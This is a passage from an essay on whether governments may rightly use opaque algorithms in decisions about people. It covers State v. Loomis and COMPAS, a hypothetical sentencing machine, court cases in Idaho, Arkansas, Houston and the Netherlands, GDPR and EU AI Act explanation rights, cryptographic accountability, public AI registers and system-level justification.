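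He also thinks that results cannot determine who has the right to rule, and that even people with a wise and kind dictator would have good reason to overthrow him. Someone who shares Danaher's mixed view can agree with this and still think that a large enough gain is worth some loss of control. Danaher gives the example of an understaffed tax office. A program could search financial records for patterns that inspectors would miss, and the extra revenue would pay for public services.

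The tax office can also check the program's results. It could audit 1,000 returns picked by the program and 1,000 picked at random. If inspectors found unpaid tax in 300 of the first group and 50 of the second, the program would clearly be useful. An honest taxpayer would lose some time showing her receipts. Most people could probably tolerate an unexplained choice of whom to audit, because a human inspector makes the final decision on evidence that both sides can see.

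Administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, may permit such programs. Abiri reports that Coglianese and Lehr (2017) set out conditions under which "regulating by robot" can remain compatible with giving reasons and with review. Their argument defends using machine learning within legal procedure, not replacing that procedure with good results. Abiri thinks that performance does not guarantee legitimacy, by which he means the public's belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. His example is social media, which let far more people speak to far larger audiences, yet many users questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules. This evidence is about what people accept, though, and they can be wrong to accept or reject a system.

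The Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* introduces an excerpt from David Weinberger's book *Everyday Chaos*. Weinberger argues that machine learning brings people face to face with a world too intricate to comprehend, and that to benefit from this they must stop insisting on always understanding it. One of his examples is from the 1940s, when American army engineers had prisoners of war build a 200-acre model of the Mississippi basin and then ran water through it to see which towns would flood. The model gave accurate results even though nobody had a mathematical theory of the whole river.

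The engineers could trust their model because they could compare it with a real river. Weinberger's argument is also about knowledge, but a state is not entitled to act on everything it knows. He himself notes that courts refuse some evidence because accepting it would encourage the police to gather it illegally.

### A sentencing machine with AlphaGo's record

Chomanski defends judging decisions by their results with a story about Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases. Hunger, prejudice and ambition distort her judgment. She then takes advice from a sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors establish that the queen's verdicts have become more accurate. Chomanski thinks people would welcome it if the queen developed an even more accurate instinct that she could not put into words. He argues that they should therefore be equally happy if she reached the same accuracy by deferring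 to the sage whenever the two women disagreed.

But the sage, unlike the queen, does not hold the office. Stone and Mittelstadt's Joe likewise has no right to set bail, however well he would do it. The story also depends heavily on its auditors. They can at least hope to check verdicts, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but sentences are much harder to check.

A hypothetical machine sentences convicted offenders and has a record like AlphaGo's. Its makers cannot say why it gives one burglar two years and another five, but they report that it is almost never wrong. Someone has to say what would count as a win in sentencing before asking whether such a record would justify obeying the machine.

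The rules of Go determine who has won, and both players accept them before they start. Criminal sentences have several aims, and people disagree about how much each one matters. A judge may want to give offenders what they deserve, deter others, keep dangerous people off the streets, or help someone reform. If desert matters most, an accountant who stole a charity's savings and will never get near other people's money again should get a longer sentence than a shoplifter who is almost certain to steal again, but the reverse is true if preventing further thefts matters most. AlphaGo's engineers needed only the result of each game to train it by self-play. To train a sentencing system, somebody would have to decide how much deserved punishment is worth one prevented theft. That number cannot be found in records of past cases, because it depends on what courts should aim to do.

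The makers could avoid the problem by counting a sentence as right if it matches what experienced judges would have given. AlphaGo's policy network began similarly, by imitating strong players, but AlphaGo's makers could use its wins against humans to show that it had become better than the players it imitated. A machine that matched judges 99% of the time would reproduce whatever is wrong with their sentences, and nobody could use that figure to show that it was better than the judges.

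Say that everyone agrees, improbably, that the only aim is to prevent new crimes. The machine sorts 1,000 offenders, jails 500 and releases 500, of whom 25 commit another crime. Its makers announce that 95% of the people it released stayed out of trouble. Two very different machines could have produced that figure:

| | Jailed, would have reoffended | Jailed, would not have reoffended | Released and reoffended |
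|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that identifies dangerous people fairly well | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Machine that chooses at random | 25 | 475 | 25 |

The court can observe only the last column. With the machine that chooses at random, 475 people who would have done no harm are in prison, but its public record looks exactly as good as the other machine's. Lazar makes the stronger claim that when judges detain people before trial, there is no fact of the matter about what those people would have done if free. The argument requires only that nobody can observe what they would have done.

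Researchers can fill in some of what is missing. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so researchers can study what happened to people whom a lenient judge released but a harsh one would probably have jailed. This gives information about borderline cases, but not about people whom every judge would jail. A court could learn much more by releasing some offenders by lottery, as in a drug trial, but Lazar thinks such trials are inconceivable for decisions like these, and voters would presumably agree.

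AlphaGo's makers had a far easier task because a computer can play out games as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun a burglar's next five years to see the effect of a shorter sentence. Even a good record might not last once people had a reason to look for weaknesses, as happened with KataGo. Defence lawyers, for example, would soon notice which details in a file led to short sentences.

If the makers of a sentencing machine had an agreed aim and could reliably check that the machine met it far better than any judge, the case for using it would be strong. Refusing it would mean more crime and more needless years in prison, for the sake of stated reasons that judges may not have acted on. A man it sentenced to five years would still need someone with the power to correct his file and change the sentence, but his complaint that he could not follow the calculation would carry much less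 weight. No court has an agreed aim or a reliable check, so for now nobody could show that a sentencing machine had a record like AlphaGo's.

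## What courts and lawmakers have required

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled without dissent that a judge may use a risk score whose formula is a trade secret, subject to conditions. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to accept secret formulas, and European law now gives some people a right to an explanation.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors dropped three other charges in return for Loomis's guilty pleas, but the judge could still consider them. The report for his sentencing hearing included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three kinds of risk. It also warned that such scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged Judge Horne to use the scores in choosing the sentence.

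Judge Horne cited the COMPAS risk scores when he ruled out probation, saying that Loomis seemed "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Judge Horne did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own conclusions and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

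On appeal, Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty. He argued that secrecy prevented him from checking whether the score was accurate. He also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while the law entitled him to a sentence based on his own case, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

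The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of this. It accepted that a sentence determined by a group-based score would be open to challenge, but thought a score considered alongside other facts gives a judge more information about the individual. It also held that taking sex into account makes the predictions more accurate. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought being a man might count against him, while the state said the software only compared men with other men. The court upheld the practice without resolving the disagreement.

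The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may consider a score as one factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the decisive one, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own.

These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually send the defendant to prison. Horne had listed the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation. The court nevertheless concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", and it relied largely on what he said after Loomis challenged the sentence. Horne may well have been right that the scores mattered little. The file listed 12 earlier arrests, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if nobody had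 mentioned COMPAS. But a provisional decision written before Horne saw the scores would have been much better evidence of their effect than his later account.

### Checking the answers instead of the formula

Loomis compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that a judge had based partly on information in a report the defendant's lawyers never saw. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis's position was different because he and Horne had the same copy of the COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record, and he could point out any wrong answers. He could also argue from other facts that the scores were inaccurate.

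Checking the answers on the form catches some mistakes, but it cannot show whether the software combined those answers correctly. Suppose a formula adds 0.1 for each earlier arrest and 0.5 for each arrest while on probation. A man with 12 arrests, four of them on probation, gets 1.2 + 2.0, or 3.2. If a programmer swaps the two weights by mistake, he gets 6.0 + 0.4, or 6.4. His score doubles even though every answer is true. Even when an answer is wrong, a person may be unable to show that it matters, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he was refused parole.

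Arguing from other facts is not much easier. If Loomis had told the court about a steady job, nobody there could have said how much the score already reflected it. To refute his ranking, he would also have needed to know whom the software had compared him with and how.

In *Gardner*, the judge relied on facts that the defendant had never seen. Giving both sides the same report prevents this, and the Wisconsin court was right that Loomis did not face that problem. But neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the score was calculated, so the judge was also less able to notice a mistake. Judges have always used opinions they can't fully check, such as a probation officer's view that someone is dangerous, and a defender of the ruling could cite that practice. But a defence lawyer can at least ask the officer what the view is based on.

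### What a warning tells a judge

The court required every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished checking its accuracy in Wisconsin;
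- the designers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But a judge who sees an 8 for a Black defendant and reads that the scores may overrate minority offenders does not know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The warning about secrecy is even less useful, since she learns from it only that she lacks the information she would need. She can ignore the score or the warnings, but she has no basis for giving the score partial weight.

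More specific warnings would help. If the report stated what share of people in Wisconsin with a score of 8 were arrested again within two years, the judge could compare that with the share for people with a 4. The state could study this without seeing the formula. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections staff in 2012 but had not completed such a study when the court ruled in 2016. Research from other states was mixed. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found it reliable overall, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The judge would still need the formula to learn how much of a score came from a defendant's age.

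The warning that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing at least makes clear what a judge should not do, but Horne had a similar warning in front of him when he cited the scores.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote to clarify that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the difference if the judge's words were the only evidence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they consider. That would give an appeal court more to review, but a trial judge could hardly do it well without knowing how the tool works.

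Abrahamson added that the justices had not understood COMPAS either. They had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the software's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The company had an obvious financial interest, but the justices could have allowed for that, and they were already citing its publications.

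In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, as the federal government had advised. The refusal left the Wisconsin court's ruling in force in that state and left courts in other states free to decide differently. It does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

### Courts that ruled against the formula

A month earlier, a federal judge in Texas had taken a much stricter view of secret scores. The Houston school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results. SAS, which owned the software, would not disclose the equations or code. Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial, because a low score could cost them their jobs and they had no meaningful way to check it. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change other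 teachers' scores.

Houston's teachers, like Loomis, could see their scores, but Smith did not think that was enough. He also saw that the court did not have to force SAS to reveal anything. If a secret formula could not meet the standard of due process, the district could stop using it and SAS could keep it secret. The district settled the case later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The calculation was complicated, but the main obstacle was secrecy. The teachers complained that nobody would let their expert see the whole calculation.

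In Idaho, a formula set the yearly care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell sharply, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, but a federal court made it disclose how the calculation worked. Experts for the recipients then found serious faults in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The obstacle here was also secrecy, and disclosure worked as its supporters hope, by letting experts show the judge what was wrong with the formula.

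Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Some lost many hours a week, and neither they nor the nurses who assessed them could say why. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, among other errors. A state judge stopped the state from using the system in 2018, but on the ground that officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The method's designer could explain it, but the people it affected had no practical way to question him. The decisions were hard to understand mostly because doing so took expertise, and poor notice made this worse.

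The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not published the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. It denied using a self-learning system, but the judges could not check this. Secrecy was therefore a problem in itself, and it also prevented the court from finding out whether the system was intrinsically opaque.

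None of these courts had to decide whether a government may use a fully disclosed model that no expert can follow. The cases were also easier to win than Loomis's. In Idaho and Arkansas the formula largely determined what people received, whereas Horne had given other reasons for Loomis's sentence. A court can also order an agency to recalculate a budget more readily than it can reopen every sentence in which a judge mentioned COMPAS.

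### Idaho's law on pretrial scores

In 2019 Idaho's legislature went further than the Wisconsin court by requiring the builders and users of pretrial risk assessment tools to open the data and records behind those tools to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court considers a defendant's score, the defendant may review all the calculations and data that produced it. Nobody may use trade secrecy to withhold this material from a party to a criminal case.

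Under that law, the man with 12 arrests could discover that someone had swapped the weights. But the law covers only pretrial tools, so a defendant who objected to a score at sentencing, as Loomis did, could not rely on it. And because the law is about disclosure, it would not remove intrinsic opacity.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies and many public bodies. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has consented or a law authorises the decision. A person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful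 information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

For years scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's non-binding introduction, and they read Article 15 as requiring a general description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, so someone entitled to contest a decision needs to know enough about it to find grounds for doing so.

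The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to deal with companies that calculate scores but leave the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued in effect that the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so treating it as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law's protection. The applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

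In 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She was refused even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and the credit agency would not fully explain why.

The court sided with the customer. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a federation of European consumer groups, quotes the court calling this a "genuine right to explanation". Selbst and Powles were therefore closer to the eventual law, at least for decisions under Article 22.

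The agency must describe, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not satisfy this duty. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how different data would have changed the result, could be enough. Such explanations can be true and still mislead, so their value depends largely on whether anyone checks them.

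Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the customer's claim. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that wants to protect a secret must inform a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The authority or court can examine the material in closed proceedings, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes. Somebody independent of the company could therefore see the formula even if the customer never does. In Loomis's case nobody independent saw the formula, and the judges only warned other judges that it was secret.

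### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including those used for public benefits, credit, employment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. A caseworker could learn from these instructions how often a fraud score is wrong, but Article 13 gives no rights to the person whose benefits she stops.

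That person would rely on Article 86, which covers most of the systems in Annex III. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the article's practical effect. BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines requiring explanations to tell people enough to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it.

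Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment came into force that postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
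| Ban on certain uses of AI, including predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13 and most other duties for systems in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
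| Article 86 | Not postponed by name, but its present effect is uncertain |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists "transparency rules" among those in force since August 2026. These rules, in Article 50, cover matters such as labelling AI-generated content, so they do not help someone find out why an office refused her claim. National Law Review confirms that the main duties for some uses, including credit assessment and law enforcement, have been delayed until December 2027.

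The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Read literally, Article 86 has given people this right since then. An Austrian government manual, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the same date before the amendment. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an agency could argue that no such systems legally exist yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them is also postponed until December 2027, so many of those who might have the right would not know to use it.

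The transition rules also give agencies a reason to buy early. If a maker first puts a program on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without extra duties, and public bodies that use the program have until August 2030 to comply. A welfare office that buys an unreadable model just before the deadline could use it for almost three years before having to meet the new standards, though the GDPR would still apply to many of its decisions.

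### Where these rules stop

Rights under Article 22 of the GDPR depend on how much influence a score has. *OQ v Land Hessen* extends them to scores that someone else follows in almost every case, but a judge who sometimes jails people with low scores and releases people with high ones probably does not draw on the scores strongly enough for Article 22 to apply. Wisconsin allows a score as long as it does not decide the case. An official who says that a score was one factor among several would therefore satisfy the Wisconsin court and probably fall outside Article 22, even though a score that changes one decision in ten can send many people to prison.

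Article 86 of the AI Act may cover more cases, since it applies to decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But it does not define how much the output must influence the decision. BEUC describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, which would again exclude a score with only a moderate influence.

Criminal justice is largely outside the GDPR. A separate EU directive applies when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data about offences. It restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access omits the GDPR's phrase about the logic involved, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply rely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. BEUC points to another CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the judges held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. That case might help such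 a defendant because it concerned police data, but it did not involve a risk score.

The AI Act covers risk assessment by law enforcement, although Article 86 allows EU and national law to make exceptions. But a system like COMPAS might be too simple to count as AI under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the legal definition. If a court agreed, a simple formula could be exempt even if it were secret, while a published neural network would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

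Intrinsic opacity is the hardest case for all these rules, because they only work if somebody can explain the decision. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company cannot answer a customer with a formula she cannot understand. A lender that uses a large neural network could describe how the network was trained and offer her some counterfactuals, but could not give the full reasons for her result. A more lenient court would accept the counterfactuals, while a strict one might conclude that the lender may not use the network for such decisions, much as Judge Smith thought Houston should give up its secret scores.

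Article 86 might require even less. A welfare office could tell a woman that its network gave her claim a fraud score of 92 out of 100, and that a caseworker stopped her payments mainly for that reason. This describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain why her claim scored 92, and the office may well not know.

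## Justifying the whole system instead of the single decision

Officials who cannot say why a network gave a woman's claim a fraud score of 92 can still answer for their decision to use it. They know what they wanted the network to find, and they can measure how often it is wrong and whom its mistakes hurt. Kroll relies on facts like these when he denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. If a forum can judge officials by such facts, a state might be able to use opaque programs and remain accountable. But people would first need some assurance that officials apply the same rule to everyone.

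### Proving that everyone got the same rule

An agency with a secret rule could apply a more lenient one to its friends, or change the rule after seeing who had applied. Publishing the code would not fully prevent this, because outsiders could not tell whether the agency had run that code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how an agency can prove that it followed one fixed rule without revealing the rule.

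Before anyone applies, the housing office with the secret points rule could feed the rule and a long random number, called the opening key, into a standard calculation. This produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, which the office publishes. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the office cannot later pass off a different rule as the original, because it cannot find another rule and key that produce the same string.

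When the office decides a case, it publishes two more commitments, one to the facts in the applicant's file and one to the result. If A is the commitment to the rule, B to the facts and C to the result, the office then has to prove this:

the rule in A, applied to the facts in B, gives the result in C

It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A well-known illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who thinks they are identical. A woman wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After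 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

A refused applicant can now check that the rule the office sealed in January produced her refusal, and that her neighbour's case used the same commitment A. If she sues, the judge can order the office to open the commitments, and he will know that the rule he sees is the one the office used.

Nobody has to understand the rule for this method to work, so in principle it can be used on a large neural network as well as on a points system, although *Accountable Algorithms* says that it is inefficient for some programs. For the same reason, the method cannot show that the rule is good. An office that turned away everyone from one street could produce a valid proof. If a programmer had swapped two weights in a risk formula by mistake, the proof would confirm that every defendant got the swapped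 weights.

An agency can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that a person's credit score would be the same if her gender were reversed. The program calculates the score both ways. But a rule that ignores gender may still use a factor that differs between men and women, such as years of part-time work, and someone has to decide whether that is unfair.

The method suits cases where the rule is already public and people only doubt that officials follow it. *Accountable Algorithms* applies it to the lottery in which the US State Department offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect the department picks favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they collaborated with the US. Programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the lottery for 2012. Nobody could check a draw by running it again, because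 the software took fresh random numbers from the computer each time.

The proposed remedy is to draw a single number in public, perhaps with ping-pong balls, and have the software calculate all its other random numbers from that one. The department would publish commitments to its code and to the list of applicants, then prove that this code and list produced the announced winners. It would still be hard to prove that the department had not added invented applicants and saved their places for friends.

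*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* adapts the same tools to court orders for surveillance, which judges cannot publish without warning the suspect.

### Checking the results from outside

An outcome audit examines what a system does to people. The auditor can compare real results for different groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, or feed the system pairs of cases that differ in one respect. Ian Ayres used the second method to study human car sellers in a 1991 study. He had testers bargain for new cars using the same strategy, and sellers gave worse prices to women and minorities than to white men.

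Testing cannot cover every case, because a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, and a program can go wrong on one that nobody tried. Auditors do better if they can read the code, because they can see which answers affect the result and test those.

The records that auditors rely on can also mislead them. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One interviewee built models for a regional police force that had very few recorded cases of human trafficking. The force had investigated car washes after a tip-off and found some cases there. Its model then predicted trafficking at car washes and nowhere else. The model would have scored very well in an audit that compared its predictions with the force's own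 records.

Veale found less secrecy than the COMPAS dispute might suggest. None of his interviewees raised trade secrets as a problem, since many of the agencies had built their own systems or kept the rights to them. British and Dutch prison services published the weights of the logistic regressions they used to predict reoffending. Officials worried that people would game a published model, but they mostly had not seen this happen.

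### Registers of government algorithms

Nobody can audit a system without knowing that it exists. Some governments therefore publish registers that list their algorithms and describe what each one does. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register gave the name of each system and the organisation responsible for it. Only two had a place to record risks, and only the American one had a place to explain how to appeal. The American register covered 21 of the 23 subjects Das and Guha looked for, but on average agencies had filled in only 55% of the fields. Argentina's register was complete but covered only five subjects.

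The US register is very ambitious, and it grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries from different years to see how agencies' answers had changed. Some had improved. The share of blank answers about who had developed a system fell from about a fifth in 2024 to under 3% in 2025.

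But agencies decide for themselves whether a system counts as "high-impact", and they have to answer questions about monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact systems in use. Of 272 systems that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the top category in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to the lowest category, which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Agencies do have to give an explanation for systems in the middle category, but the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries there.

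PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 register. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Even for high-impact systems already in use, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 45% of entries. Nearly all of those blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department reported that one of its patient-risk scores used race, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but in 2025 it left the same question blank, so the latest register no longer includes this information. The 2025 form also dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

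Other governments have different problems. Britain's register held 125 records when the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* described it. They covered every relevant tool that ministries had identified by March 2025, but not all the tools of the public bodies attached to those ministries. The examples in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) include a supercomputer for weather forecasts and a program that helps choose which garages to inspect. British records are almost completely filled in, but Das and Guha could match only six of them with the 135 British systems in a separate European collection. Different definitions and missed matches may partly explain the small overlap, though it is hard to believe that either list is close to complete.

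Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), many were hard to find or contained little information.

Registers help journalists and auditors who know what to look for, and they can show officials which systems their colleagues are using. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's register, raises the worry that registers could become another burden for citizens who are not equipped to interpret them. A register entry also does not oblige anyone to defend the system it describes.

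### What officials would have to defend

Pamuk wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification, a public defence of a system's aims, design choices and effects. She lists five things that might need justifying: one person's result, the rule behind it, the program's target, how well its makers trained it to hit that target, and its effects on different groups. Most methods of explanation deal with the result and the rule. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three, which officials can defend even when nobody can follow the calculation.

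Suppose the welfare office investigates a large random sample of claims to find out what its fraud network would do at two different settings:

| Office stops payments at a score of | Claims stopped | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 or more | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Moving from 90 to 70 catches 60 more fraudulent claims and stops payments to 140 more honest people, more than two for each extra fraud. Anyone can debate whether that is worth it without knowing how the network works. The minister would have to defend the choice in public. If most of the 150 honest people whose payments were stopped turned out to be casual workers, she would have to defend that too.

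Pamuk compares such choices to new budget rules or changes to benefits. They create winners and losers, so officials must do more than show that they obeyed existing law. Officials owe the public what Waldron calls agent accountability. Like politicians, they may appeal to values that only their own party's supporters share, as long as somebody can question them and impose consequences. A legislative committee or a public hearing could do this, and protesters and journalists can add pressure. Pamuk tests the idea on three cases.

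### Visas, exam grades and child welfare

The US State Department calls its AI search of foreign students' posts "Catch and Revoke". According to Pamuk, the department first cited a 1952 immigration law to justify revoking visas, and later mentioned only a check of criminal records. The public did not learn how many of the 1,400 revocations in the first weeks came from the AI tool.

Disclosing the phrases the tool weighs most heavily would not settle much. If the list included verses from the Quran, people would suspect bias but could not be sure. Pamuk would ask how the tool's makers defined support for terrorism, and whether they trained it on every kind of terrorist group or only some. She would also ask whether it flags students from some countries more often, and how many mistaken revocations officials would accept to catch one sympathiser. The department could answer these questions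 without explaining any individual output.

In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, held that officials had violated the right to free speech by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. He could judge the policy without knowing how the software that screened their posts worked. But a student could not learn from his ruling whether the software had misread her posts.

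England's exam algorithm came much closer to what Pamuk wants. The pandemic forced the government to cancel the 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of this year's students. Suppose that in earlier years 10% of a school's physics students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. In a class of 20, the top two students would get As and the next six Bs. The third student would get a B however good she was. The real calculation also adjusted for the class's earlier exam results. Teachers' predictions tended to be generous, and Ofqual relied on them for very small classes, which were more common in private schools.

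Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Ofqual published its method the same day, in a report of more than 300 pages. Students protested, and four days later the government withdrew the calculated grades and let students use the grades their teachers had predicted. The head of Ofqual and the education department's most senior civil servant soon left their posts, while the education secretary stayed for another year.

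Pamuk gives much of the credit to the explanations the government published, which let the public trace the unfair grades to the government's aims of limiting grade inflation and keeping results in line with past years. She may overstate their role, since students could already compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they all got their results on the same morning. But the explanations did make it harder to treat the harm as a computer fault, though the prime minister, Boris Johnson, still told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades.

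In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool draws on records from services such as child welfare, jails and mental health care, and staff use the score along with their own judgment to decide whether to send an investigator. Few agencies have been as open as the county, which shared its methods and much of its data, commissioned an ethics study and two outside evaluations, and let a researcher watch the staff at work.

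Experts who studied the tool still disagree. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found racial disparities in the scores. If staff had always followed the tool, the share of calls they investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. The actual gap was 9 points because staff often overruled the tool. Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminates against poor families, who appear in more public records.

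Some of these findings are compatible, since a biased score can lead to fairer decisions if staff correct it. More research might show whether this happens, but it cannot settle whether a county should count a family's use of public services against them. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended such choices in a forum that the affected families could reach.

### Robodebt and a rule anyone could follow

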